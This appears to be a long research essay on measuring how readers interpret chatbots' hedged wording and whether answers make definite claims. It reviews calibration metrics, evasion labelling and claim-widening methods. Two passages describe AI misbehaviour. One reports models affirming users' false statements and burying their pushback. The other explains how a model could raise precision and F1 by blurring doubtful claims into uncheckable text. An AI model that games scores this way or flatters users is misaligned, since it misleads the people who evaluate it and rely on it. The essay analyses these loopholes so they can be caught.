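A concentration below 2 can mean that readers are split into two groups. If four readers answer 10, 10, 90 and 90%, the concentration is about 0.6 and the fitted curve has a peak at each end. If they answer 30, 30, 70 and 70%, they are still split, but the concentration is about 5 and the curve has a single peak at 50%, which none of them chose. Since "possible" does split people into groups, the raw answers are worth checking before relying on the curve.

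Concentration also depends on where a phrase falls on the probability scale. In Kucharski's quiz, answers varied less for "almost certain" (standard deviation 5.8 points) than for "likely" (10.3 points). Yet "likely" has the higher concentration, about 17 compared with 13, if we use the medians of 75% and 95% in place of the means. This is because the formula compares the variance with *m*(1 − *m*), the largest variance possible at that mean, which is small near 95%. The adjustment may be sensible, because going from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong by a factor of five. But it means that concentration and standard deviation are not interchangeable.

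The last column of the table shows what the readers would do. If an inspection is worth its price above a probability of 40%, everyone who read "about even" pays for it. Of the five who read "a real plausibility", three pay and two don't. These five readers form ten pairs, and in six of them the two people choose differently. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, explain why decisions reveal these differences: "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions."

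Whether readers split depends on the threshold, and at 10% all five readers of "a real plausibility" would pay. A researcher who doesn't know the threshold can average over all possible thresholds. Two readers who answer 15% and 50% choose differently when the threshold lies between those figures, as 35% of thresholds from 0 to 100% do. The chance that two readers choose differently, averaged over all thresholds, is therefore the average gap between their answers. That gap is 1.6 points for "about even" and 33 points for "a real plausibility", which is about the average gap between two people who pick their numbers at random.

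The average gap is therefore a good general measure of reader spread. It has a direct meaning for decisions and doesn't require fitting a curve.

### When one reader has no single number

So far each reader has given one number, but a person who reads "likely" may have a range in mind. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured such ranges in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* using *membership functions*. A membership function gives each probability a value from 0, if the phrase doesn't fit it at all, to 1, if the phrase fits it perfectly. Each function describes how one person understands the phrase in one context.

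The researchers showed probabilities as colored areas on spinners, so that people could judge them without using numbers. In one task, people compared two spinners and indicated how much better a phrase described one than the other. The researchers calculated membership functions from these comparisons, and the functions satisfactorily predicted people's judgments in a separate task, in which they compared two phrases as descriptions of one spinner. People differed a lot, but each person's judgments were stable.

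Suppose a homeowner gives "a real plausibility" a membership of 0.5 at 20%, 1 at 40%, 1 at 60% and 0.5 at 80%. Wallsten and Budescu describe a way to summarize such a function by weighting each probability by its membership. The weighted mean is 50%, and the weighted standard deviation is about 19 points, so the phrase is almost as vague to this homeowner as it is across the five readers in the table.

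Real readers also interpret probability phrases as wide ranges. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could mean, the typical gap was about 10 points for "almost certain" and over 50 points for "possible". In a study by Hamm that Wallsten and Budescu cite, the median gap was zero for only three of 19 terms: "absolutely impossible", "tossup" and "absolutely certain".

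Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, call it meaningless to average everyone's membership functions into one curve per phrase. They tested 20 graduate students by two methods, on spinners with probabilities from 32% to 77%. Of the 40 resulting functions for "possible", 22 had a single peak, six rose steadily, three fell steadily and nine had no sensible shape. Averaging a rising and a falling function can produce a flat line that describes neither person.

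The method also affects how vague a phrase appears. For 52 of the 100 combinations of person and phrase, the functions were clearly broader when people rated spinners one at a time than when they compared them in pairs. The reverse was true for only about a dozen. The pairwise results agreed slightly better with a separate ranking task, so one-at-a-time ratings may exaggerate vagueness. By contrast, Reagan and colleagues measured 18 expressions by asking for a best number, for a range, and for the expressions that suited a given number, and the three methods gave highly consistent results. It seems easier to establish roughly what probability a phrase stands for than how vague it is.

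Membership functions are probably too slow for a chatbot developer to collect, since the pairwise method takes 15 judgments per phrase from each person, even with only six spinners. Quicker surveys ask each reader for a single number, but some of the differences between readers' numbers would also appear if the same reader answered twice. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, people chose phrases or numbers for spinners on several occasions. In about half of the cases, one person's choices varied more between occasions than choices varied between people.

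### Phrases as distributions

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase as a Beta distribution. For example, they suggest that "maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 50% and a concentration of 4. Earlier researchers often used a single number, such as 90% for "high confidence". Wang and colleagues object that this ignores both the range each person has in mind and the differences between people. They fitted their distributions to surveys of radiologists and of people on social media.

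This representation keeps the information that an average discards, but it combines differences between readers with the range of probabilities each reader has in mind. About 35% of a Beta(2, 2) curve lies below 40%. If the curve's width comes from differences between readers, about a third of them would refuse an inspection that the rest would buy. If all readers instead share the same broad range, they might all make the same choice. A survey that asks each person for only one number can't distinguish these cases.

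Measured calibration also depends on where the distributions come from. In question-answering tests, Wang and colleagues compared distributions from the social media survey with ones GPT-4o wrote for its own list of phrases. The models were better calibrated with GPT-4o's phrases and distributions. That helps software that converts a model's phrases back into numbers, but a homeowner hasn't seen GPT-4o's list and will read "likely" as people in a survey do.

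### Five ratings for each sentence

Surveys of fixed phrases can't cover everything a chatbot might write. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of whole sentences for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They gave four language models a set of questions with the correct answers and had them write each answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal. They sampled 10,000 of 40,000 such sentences and paid five online workers to rate the confidence of each one from 0 to 100.

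The researchers wanted one reliable number per sentence, so they removed much of the disagreement from fifty thousand ratings that would have been an excellent source for measuring how much readers differ. They first identified workers who had followed the instruction to rate refusals at 0. For each confidence level, they took the mean of these workers' ratings and discarded every rating, from any worker, more than one standard deviation from that mean. This left 12,762 ratings. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings and averaged the remaining ratings for each sentence.

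Some workers had clearly misread the task, such as those who rated a refusal at 100. But only a quarter of answers fell within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with about two-thirds in a bell-shaped distribution. Either most of the ratings were careless, or ordinary readers vary much more than the workers who set the limits. The filter removes both careless ratings and real differences between readers.

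A similar filter applied to the five readers' answers for "a real plausibility" would keep those between about 25% and 71%, dropping 15% and 80% and leaving 30%, 50% and 65%. The mean would hardly change, but the concentration would rise from 3.6 to about 11 even though the phrase is no clearer.

The researchers used their ratings to train a *mapper*, a small language model that reads a sentence and returns one confidence score. They trained it on sentences that had too few surviving ratings for the final set, then tested it on the 1,622 sentences in that set. Its typical error was about 7 points. GPT-5's was about 14 points when the researchers simply asked for a score, and about 17 with a longer prompt that other researchers had used to measure decisiveness. The mapper had the advantage of being trained on ratings from the same survey. It was also much faster, scoring a benchmark in about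 a second, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes.

The mapper works well for estimating average decisiveness over thousands of answers. It can't measure clarity, because it returns one number and so could give "about even" and "a real plausibility" the same score. Tao and colleagues write that both 30% and 70% could be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and recommend that later work predict distributions.

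### Faithfulness Divergence

Several of the same researchers did use distributions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, where Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduce a score called *Faithfulness Divergence*. It measures how surprising the truth would be to someone who had relied on an answer's wording. (This is not the same as faithful calibration, which compares wording with the model's intrinsic confidence.) The calculation has five steps:

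1. Ask several readers, or models standing in for them, how likely the wording makes the answer sound. Fit a Beta distribution with parameters α and β.
2. Check whether the answer was correct.
3. Add 1 to α if it was correct, or 1 to β if it was wrong. This is the standard way to update a Beta distribution after one observation.
4. Calculate how far the curve moved, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a common measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero if they are identical.
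5. Multiply the result by the original concentration, α + β.

A lower score is better. Suppose the readers' curve is flat, with α = β = 1, and the answer turns out to be correct. The updated curve then has α = 2 and β = 1. The divergence between the two curves is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, and multiplying it by the concentration of 2 gives a score of about 0.39.

The multiplication is there because one observation hardly moves a highly concentrated curve. Without the multiplication, a false statement that all readers took as near-certain would seem less surprising than one that divided them. Yeh and colleagues tested this on four groups of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Before the multiplication, wrong answers with a mean confidence of 81% and high concentration had a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.59 for wrong answers with a mean of 66% and low concentration. The final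 scores were 2.93 and 0.49, so the more confident wrong answers scored higher, as the researchers wanted.

But the same multiplication makes the score unsuitable for measuring clarity. The table shows that when the readers' mean is 50%, the score is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Concentration | Faithfulness Divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

The vaguest phrase gets the best score. In the five-reader example, "about even" scores 0.50, while "a real plausibility" does better whether the joists are rotten (about 0.47) or sound (0.40). The problem also arises away from 50%. For a correct answer that readers put at 90% on average, the score worsens slightly, from 0.04 to 0.06, as the concentration rises from 1 to 100.

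It also appears in the researchers' own test, where lower scores are better. Correct answers with a mean confidence of 45% and a concentration of 6 scored 0.55. The wrong answers with a mean of 66% scored better, at 0.49, because their concentration was only 1.

Yeh and colleagues want the score to rise with agreement, since a falsehood that everyone believes is worse than one that leaves people in doubt. They can reply that they never meant it to measure clarity. They describe it as a diagnostic to use alongside calibration and warn against treating it as a training target. A developer who trained a model only to lower the score could succeed by making its answers vaguer.

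Treating a group of readers as one person is also a problem. A single person with a broad, weakly held estimate would feel little surprise. But the homeowner who took "a real plausibility" to mean 80% and then found sound joists would be just as surprised whether or not another reader had taken it to mean 15%. Clarity therefore needs its own score, calculated from readers' answers alone, before anyone checks whether the claim is true.

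The fitting method also has a fallback rule worth changing. The formula for concentration fails when all the ratings are identical, because the variance is zero, and when the variance is too large. In both cases, Yeh and colleagues use the number of ratings as the concentration. Four readers who all answer 50% therefore get a concentration of 4, as do four readers split evenly between 0% and 100%. The average gap between readers avoids this problem, since it is zero for the first group and 67 points for the second.

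### Can language models stand in for readers?

Recruiting people to rate every answer is expensive, so Yeh and colleagues used three small language models as readers and had each score every answer three times. The models' scores correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings from Tao and colleagues' dataset.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' prompt included human averages and standard deviations for various hedges from the same dataset. They also told the models how to score particular cases, such as giving unhedged statements a score near 100. Most importantly, they compared confidence scores, not the spread of those scores. Three models could match the human average for every sentence and still agree with each other on sentences that people score very differently.

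LLM judges can also compare phrases without giving numbers. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) extracted 42 common hedges from chest X-ray reports. Four models compared pairs of sentences containing these hedges and picked the sentence that expressed more certainty that a finding was present. The researchers then used an algorithm designed for ranking players in competitive games to rank the phrases from these results. Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 78% of them on average, with individual doctors ranging from 66% to 86%.

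Rabaey and colleagues chose this approach partly because radiologists' own ratings of hedges had varied too much to be reliable. A stable ranking is useful for labeling thousands of reports, but it shows how strong a phrase is, not how clear. The doctors who read the reports still interpret the phrases differently, and a clarity score needs to record the disagreement that Rabaey and colleagues wanted to avoid.

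To test whether models can replace people here, a researcher could collect unfiltered human ratings for a few hundred sentences, calculate the average gap between readers for each sentence, and check whether the gaps between models are large for the same sentences. Until LLM judges pass such a test, they are better suited to estimating decisiveness than how much readers differ.

### Context and several hedges in one sentence

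A score for "probably" may not apply to every sentence that contains it. Rabaey and colleagues note that "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". They therefore ranked each of 2,066 uncertain statements separately, using the sentence around the hedge. In the comparisons, they replaced the disease name with a placeholder so that the models would judge only the wording. Readers see the disease name, however, and it can change how they interpret the hedge.

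Yeh and colleagues averaged over context. To score a hedge, they had a model write it into 20 sentences based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home", and pooled all the judges' scores. The pooled scores describe the hedge in general, but their spread mixes disagreement between judges with differences between sentences. If the judges agreed on what a hedge meant in each sentence, but that meaning varied from sentence to sentence, the hedge would look as vague as one they disagreed about.

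Combinations of hedges are even harder to score. In "I think the leak may possibly have reached the joists", a reader could treat the three hedges as one cautious phrase, or lower the probability once for each hedge. Rapoport and colleagues tested whether simple rules could predict the effect of adding just one word. One proposed rule for "very" is to square every membership value, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 while 1 stays at 1. A more general version of this rule fitted seven people's judgments. The effect of "rather" was unsystematic, and none of the available rules described it.

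Adding up scores from a list of phrases is therefore unreliable, and it's safer to show people the whole sentence. But then every new sentence needs new readers. A mapper could reduce that need if it predicted both the average confidence and how much readers disagree. Training one would require ratings that still contain the disagreement, like the 50,000 that Tao and colleagues had before filtering.

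### Where to draw the line

None of these measures has an agreed value at which a phrase becomes uninterpretable. One cut-off on spread is Wark's rule, which required 70% of answers to lie within ten points of the most common one. In the five-reader example, "about even" passes easily, but "a real plausibility" fails because no two answers are within ten points of each other, so there is no most common answer.

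A cut-off on spread is convenient because a developer can apply it without knowing the reader's situation. But it can give the wrong result for a particular decision. As with the $500 inspection, readers may make the same choice even when they interpret the phrase very differently, or different choices when their interpretations are close.

Alternatively, a researcher might call a phrase uninterpretable for a given decision if more than one reader in five would choose differently from the majority. This cut-off on split decisions is closer to the definition of "uninterpretable", but the result changes with the threshold.

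| Decision threshold | "About even": readers who would act | "A real plausibility": readers who would act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 40% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 49% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 70% | None | 1 of 5 |

The row for 49% shows a weakness of counting splits. Readers of "about even" split there only because one of them answered 48%, and someone that close to the threshold has little to lose from either choice. One remedy is to leave out readers within five points of the threshold. This removes all the readers of "about even", while those of "a real plausibility" still split two against two.

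Small samples are a problem for both kinds of cut-off. If three out of five readers would act, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%. If 60 out of 100 would, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Five ratings per sentence are enough to compare large sets of answers, but not to declare a single sentence uninterpretable.

When the decision is known, as it is for a homeowner with a quote for an inspection, the share of readers on each side of the threshold is the better measure. For a chatbot that answers strangers, the average gap between readers is more practical because it covers all thresholds at once. No natural cutoff on that scale separates clear phrases from uninterpretable ones, so it makes more sense for a developer to publish the gap itself than a pass or fail.

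## How can one tell whether an answer makes a definite claim at all?

The probabilities readers assign to a statement mean little if each reader has a different event in mind. Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, use a thought experiment called the *clairvoyance test* to check for this problem. You imagine someone who knows every fact about the past, present and future but won't interpret your words. If this clairvoyant could say whether your statement is true without asking what you meant, the statement is precise enough to put a probability on.

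Applying the test to a hedged answer starts with removing the probability phrase. A clairvoyant has no use for "70%" or "a real plausibility", because she already knows what happened, and a single outcome can't prove a 70% estimate right or wrong. That leaves the chatbot's claim that "the leak has affected the structure". The clairvoyant knows how wet every joist is and how much weight it can bear, but she still has to ask what counts as "affected", what counts as "the structure" and which date you mean. Her questions are about details the chatbot left out, so the test also shows how to repair the sentence.

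Often the easiest way to make a vague claim definite is to name someone who will judge it. For example, "A joist is badly damaged" can become "The surveyor you hire this month will tell you to replace a joist." The clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as "badly damaged", but she can foresee what the surveyor will say. The standard for replacing a joist is as vague as before, but now one person applies it and everyone can find out the result.

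Some claims pass the test too easily. A clairvoyant who sees the whole future can say whether "the joists will rot eventually" is true, but a homeowner who finds sound joists next year can't call it false, so a definite claim also needs a date. Other claims, such as "the first drop reached the joist on March 3", are true or false even though nobody will ever find out which. Anyone scoring a chatbot's answers therefore also needs a practical way to check whether their claims are true.

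A conditional claim can sound precise but turn out to be impossible to check. For example, "If nobody repairs the pipe, a joist will fail by next winter" can't be checked once a plumber has repaired the pipe. The usual solution is to cancel such a claim when its condition isn't met.

### Clear replies, ambivalent replies and open refusals

No clairvoyant is available, so researchers have to ask people to judge answers. The most developed labeling scheme comes from work on politicians. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the regular SemEval contests in language processing, in which teams built programs to detect evasive replies. The scheme has three main labels. A *clear reply* gives the requested information, an *ambivalent* reply looks like an answer but allows several interpretations, and a *clear non-reply* openly withholds the information.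 These divide into nine finer labels, shown here with invented replies to the question "Are the joists damaged?"

| Main label | Finer label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, they are damaged." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I would set money aside for new joists." |
| Ambivalent | General | "Long leaks are bad for timber." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "The one nearest the pipe is." |
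| Ambivalent | Deflection | "What matters with joists is keeping them ventilated." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Have you thought about new tiles?" |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | "I'd rather not comment on structural damage." |
| Clear non-reply | Ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the floor joists or the ceiling joists?" |

The data come from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split the interviews into 3,445 pairs, each with one question and its reply. Three annotators trained by a political science expert checked and labeled the pairs. For the contest, the researchers added 237 new pairs, each labeled by two people.

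Annotators agreed almost perfectly when separating clear replies from clear non-replies, with a *Fleiss' kappa* of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less when the ambivalent label was involved. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) gives the agreement as 0.65 between ambivalent and clear replies, and 0.71 between ambivalent replies and non-replies. Thomas and colleagues (2026) give these two figures the other way round. Among the finer labels, agreement fell to 0.43 between "general" and "implicit", so even trained readers apparently find it hard to tell a generality from an implied answer.

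The organizers scored contestants by *macro-F1*, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best team reached 0.89 out of 1 on the three main labels and 0.68 on the nine finer ones. These scores are somewhat generous, because a program got credit if it matched any of the annotators. The March 2026 version of the organizers' paper gives a baseline of 0.68 for both sets of labels, but Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that the final version revised it to 0.82 for the main labels and 0.57 for the finer ones. Only seven teams matched or beat the revised baseline on each set.

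The winning team had its language model choose one of the nine finer labels and then looked up which main label it belonged to, instead of asking the model directly whether a reply was clear. Finer labels also helped Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. GPT-5's score rose from 64 to 72 out of 100, mainly because they added descriptions of the finer labels to the definitions of the three main ones. Giving language models the interviewer's whole turn, instead of just the question being scored, added about five points on average. Sage and Greco trained a smaller model and found practically no difference between predicting the main label directly and deriving it from a finer one, so the benefit of finer labels may be limited to large models that work from written instructions.

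### Where the programs go wrong

The errors matter more here than the rankings, because anyone who uses an LLM judge to look for definite claims is likely to see the same errors. Replies that openly give no answer are easy to spot. The best system that Tran Tan and Dinh Thien built scored 1.00 on requests for clarification and 0.82 on admissions of ignorance. But it scored only about 0.3 on implicit, general, dodging and deflecting replies, and 0.13 on partial ones.

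The system also tended to read more into replies than was there. It labeled 42% of implicit replies as explicit, and Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest that it often mistook a reply on the right topic for a direct one. When it mislabeled a general reply, it most often chose "implicit", as if the platitude contained a hidden answer. A judge that does this would tend to credit the leak sentence with a claim that a generous reader could supply.

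Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found that a smaller model sometimes marked direct replies as ambivalent because they contained tentative words. One example is "I believe we will consider raising funds", which they class as a direct reply. The clairvoyant would be less satisfied with it, since she would want to know what counts as considering. The model also marked ambivalent replies as clear when it relied on a concrete statement and missed the qualification after it.

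That example shows the main limit of using the scheme to judge chatbots. Annotators compare a reply with the question, so they can rate a reply as clear even if it is as vague as the question. If the homeowner asks "Has the leak affected the structure?" and the chatbot answers "Yes, it has", the reply is explicit but fails the clairvoyance test. A reply can also pass the test without being explicit.

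| Reply to "Has the leak affected the structure?" | Likely label | Definite claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it has." | Clear reply | No |
| "The surveyor you hire this month will find mold on the tiles." | Ambivalent | Yes |
| "There is a real plausibility that it has." | Probably ambivalent | No |
| "I can't tell from a description." | Clear non-reply | None about the structure, and the reader can see this |

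The scheme also has no label for answers that give a probability. "There is a 40% chance that you will have to replace a joist" could count as explicit, because it answers the question as precisely as the speaker can, or as ambivalent, because it leaves the outcome open. Politicians rarely give probabilities, but a careful chatbot might do so often.

No published study appears to have applied the scheme to chatbot answers. *PolERo* (2026) extends it to Romanian presidential interviews, where a linguist had to redraw some of the boundaries between categories. Scores from interviews may not carry over to chatbots, because about 59% of the replies in the training data are ambivalent. A program trained on this data would probably find too much evasion in a chatbot that usually answers directly. A developer who wanted to use the scheme would first need to label a few hundred chatbot answers by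 hand.

### When the claim is there but readers miss it

A different labeling scheme, from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), does come from chatbot answers. The paper examines what models do when a user's message contains a factual error. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements, such as one naming the wrong capital city, and put them into three kinds of prompt. One asked directly whether the statement was true. The other two presented the false statement as a topic, on which a student wanted search terms or a professor wanted academic papers. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

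The researchers marked individual phrases in each answer instead of giving the whole answer one label. They labeled "is false" as explicit refutation and "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as indirect pushback. They also marked praise ("excellent and insightful") and confirmation ("validates your finding").

When the student or professor asked for help, 65.3% of answers contained some pushback. Typically, fewer than half of these included an explicit refutation. Models both pushed back and affirmed the false statement in 29.4% of all answers to such requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its answers. Models usually put the affirmation first.

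Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this, because the models generally pushed back more, and more explicitly, when asked directly whether the statement was true. So a model that could make a definite claim can still write a weaker one. "Increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" fails the clairvoyance test because it doesn't specify who holds this view, since when, or whether the oversimplification is nearly right or badly wrong.

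The researchers then tested what readers took from such answers. They recruited 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese and assigned each to one type of answer. Everyone read five answers about false statements and rated each statement's accuracy from 1 to 5, before and after reading the answer about it. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers also had them pick search terms from each answer.

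| Type of answer | English speakers who then rated the false statements inaccurate | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% of ratings | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. For Chinese speakers, the only answers that significantly corrected beliefs were those that first affirmed the statement and then challenged it indirectly. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the others, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of background.

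More than half of the English and German speakers' ratings didn't mark the false statement as inaccurate, even after an explicit refutation. This may be partly because answers to these requests averaged about 47 lines, with only two or three lines of pushback, and the participants were busy looking for search terms. Someone studying for a real exam might read more carefully, or might also skim.

The researchers also tried making models begin their answers with "Wait a minute". This could make models push back more often, and in English some pushed back as often as they did when asked directly. However, some of the increase came from models rejecting true statements.

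A procedure that checks an answer one sentence at a time could find "this statement is false" on line 31 and record a definite claim, even if most readers did not take that claim from the answer. To find out what an answer claims in practice, researchers have to show people the whole answer and ask them what it claims.

### How vagueness can raise an accuracy score

Researchers usually score long answers for accuracy by splitting them into short claims and checking each against a trusted source. *Precision* is the share of checked claims that are true. If a chatbot makes ten checkable claims about the leak and eight are true, its precision is 8/10, or 0.80. Suppose one of the two false claims is "your pipe is copper". If the chatbot instead writes "the pipe material may be a factor", and makes the other false claim equally vague, the checker finds nothing to check in either sentence and drops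 both. Precision rises to 8/8, or 1.00, although the homeowner has gained no new true information.

A chatbot can get the same result by replacing its false claims with true but nearly empty ones, such as "the pipe is made of some solid material". The next table compares how four scores respond. It assumes that a complete answer contains 12 particular facts and that each of the eight original true claims covers one of them.

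| Score | Two false claims | Both blurred until uncheckable | Both replaced by near-empty truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, with uncheckable statements dropped | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True claims as a share of all ten statements | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Recall (share of the 12 facts covered) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Counting every statement closes the first loophole but not the second. Neither loophole raises recall, but recall also ignores false claims, so a chatbot could raise it by guessing. Many people use *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to prevent one-sided answers, but vagueness still raises it because precision rises and recall doesn't fall. The first loophole also affects calibration scores. Researchers can only score claims whose truth they know, so a model that makes its shakiest claims vague is scored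 on an easier set.

Some of the improvement is deserved, because a homeowner is better off reading an empty sentence than believing a false one. But the vague sentence scores the same as leaving the subject out or saying "I don't know what your pipe is made of", and only the last lets the homeowner know to check. A fairer scorecard would report precision alongside the share of statements with no checkable claim, and would count open admissions of ignorance separately.

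Blurring claims at random wouldn't help a model, because on average it would lose true and false claims in proportion. The loophole only pays if the model has some idea which of its claims are doubtful, and a model with that knowledge could have expressed the doubt clearly. (Whether training pushes models toward vagueness is a separate question.)

Tests with short answers are often too strict about specificity. If the answer key says "New York", a strict grader will mark "a city on the East Coast" as wrong. This prevents a model from scoring by being vague, but it also gives no credit for a broader answer that is true and useful. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, call many automatic metrics too rigid for this reason. They changed the grading instructions so that a true answer wouldn't be marked down for being general. Their grading can therefore accept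 true answers with almost no content, so it needs a separate measure of specificity.

### Broad claims can be definite

Jiang and colleagues treat a claim as a set of possible answers. "The largest US city is Los Angeles" allows one answer, and "the largest US city is a coastal city" allows many. "I don't know" allows all of them. A model that is unsure of a narrow claim can therefore widen the set until it is confident that the truth lies inside, instead of putting "possibly" in front. Their method works as follows:

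1. Ask the model the same question many times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer.
3. Add the answers closest in meaning to it, until the set covers a chosen share of the samples.
4. Have a language model write one claim that is true of every answer in the set and false of the others.
5. Choose the required share by testing the method on questions with known answers.

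Suppose an AI is asked for the largest US city 20 times and answers Los Angeles nine times, New York seven times and Chicago four times.

| Answers in the set | Share of attempts | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | "It is Los Angeles." |
| Los Angeles, New York | 80% | "It is a coastal city." |
| Los Angeles, New York, Chicago | 100% | "It is Los Angeles, New York or Chicago." |

With a required share of 75%, the model would answer "a coastal city". This is true whether the question is about population (New York) or area (Sitka, Alaska), while "Los Angeles" is wrong on both readings. "Coastal" is still slightly vague, since someone might call Chicago's lakeshore a coast. "A city on the ocean" would remove that ambiguity.

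The researchers add answers by closeness, not by how often the model gave them. If the model mostly dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2016 or 2019, they add 2019 first, even if 2016 was more common. This makes the claim easier to put into words ("2019 or 2020"), but the set may need more answers to cover the same share of attempts.

The last step is necessary because a model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. The researchers use a statistical method called *learn-then-test*. For each possible share λ, they measure the error rate *R*(λ) of the widened claims on questions with known answers, and keep only values of λ for which they can reject the hypothesis that the true error rate is above a chosen limit ε. The result is a guarantee of the form

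P(*R*(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, for example, the procedure has at least a 90% chance of picking a λ with an error rate of 20% or less. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, not any single answer or very different questions.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. A 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, was right more often than GPT-4o when allowed to give less specific answers. They also report higher accuracy on Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions that people typed into Google. These results show that a model can trade detail for accuracy in a controlled way. However, the grading accepted broader answers from the small model, and a model that answered every "where" question with "somewhere on Earth" would be right every time. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show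 that the small model knew more than GPT-4o.

Widening can also go wrong by making a claim vague instead of broad. One of the researchers in Jiang and colleagues' study marked by hand which possible answers each of 55 widened claims allowed. They had to leave out two questions about people because the claims depended on subjective judgments, such as whether a name belonged to a famous chemist. "A chemist born before 1900" might cover as many people as "a famous chemist", but readers can work out who is included only from the first. On the other 53 questions, 81% of the answers the researcher marked as allowed belonged to the intended set, and the researcher marked 91% of the answers in those sets.

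The method gives the homeowner a definite answer, though not always a useful one. Suppose that in 20 attempts at the leak question, the chatbot predicts dry joists once, surface damp eight times, and a joist that needs replacing 11 times. The claim "the surveyor you hire this month will find a damp or rotten joist" covers 95% of the attempts, and the clairvoyant could settle it. But the $500 inspection only pays off if it finds rot, and the claim doesn't distinguish rot from harmless damp. "There is about a 55% chance of a joist that needs replacing" doesn't rule out any outcome, but it gives the homeowner a number to compare with the 10% threshold.

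Jiang and colleagues would reply that people can't tell what "possibly" means, and that even "an 80% chance" leaves open whether the model is 80% sure or is right 80% of the time. That objection is fair, but it partly applies to widened claims too. If the researchers set the error limit at 20%, one widened claim in five could be false, and the model would still state it without a hedge. Readers would probably take it as close to certain, since people normally make unhedged statements about things they know. A broad claim therefore needs a probability as much as a narrow one, unless it is so broad that hardly any doubt remains.

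### A procedure that covers both questions

The studies above judge different things, and an answer can pass each of their checks and still be of no use to the reader.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement or accuracy | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Whether a reply gives the requested information | Kappa of 0.65 to 0.97 for pairs of main labels | Whether the information is definite |
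| *Pushback in a Haystack* | Whether a phrase rejects or endorses the user's statement | Kappa of 0.80 to 0.89 between two people | Whether readers notice the phrase |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which possible answers a claim allows | 81% precision, 91% recall | Whether the claim is narrow enough to use |

The high agreement in *Pushback in a Haystack* may be partly because annotators in languages other than English started with labels that the lead annotator had proposed. The check by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to the clairvoyance test. A researcher can give people a list of possible findings and ask which ones would make the claim true, which is less abstract than asking whether the claim is definite.

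This check can be combined with the measures of reader spread. The combination proposed below still needs testing as a whole, though researchers have tried versions of its parts.

To **extract the claim**, an evaluator can show several people the whole answer and ask each to write down what it claims about the question, leaving out the probability phrase. If most of them miss the claim, as many readers apparently did with the buried refutations, the evaluator records that and stops. When there are thousands of answers, a language model can draft the list of claims, but a person should compare a sample with the original wording, because a model that reads hints as explicit statements will tend to make vague claims more definite.

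**Check that it can be settled.** Write a short list of things that someone might find, with a date, and have each person mark whether the claim would then be true or false. With five readers, the leak answer might produce this result:

| What a surveyor finds this month | Readers who call "the leak has affected the structure" true |
|---|---|
| Dry, sound joists | 0 of 5 |
| Damp joists, but sound wood | 2 of 5 |
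| Soft wood in a joist that can stay | 4 of 5 |
| A joist that needs replacing | 5 of 5 |

One way to test whether a claim about a floor's condition is definite is to give several readers a list of possible inspection findings and ask whether the claim would be true or false given each one. If the readers agree about the extremes but disagree about the findings in between, the claim isn't definite. The list should include borderline findings, because almost any claim will pass if the only choices are perfect joists and a collapsed floor. The test also shows how specific the claim is. If readers mark every finding as "true", the claim rules out nothing, even though they agree perfectly.

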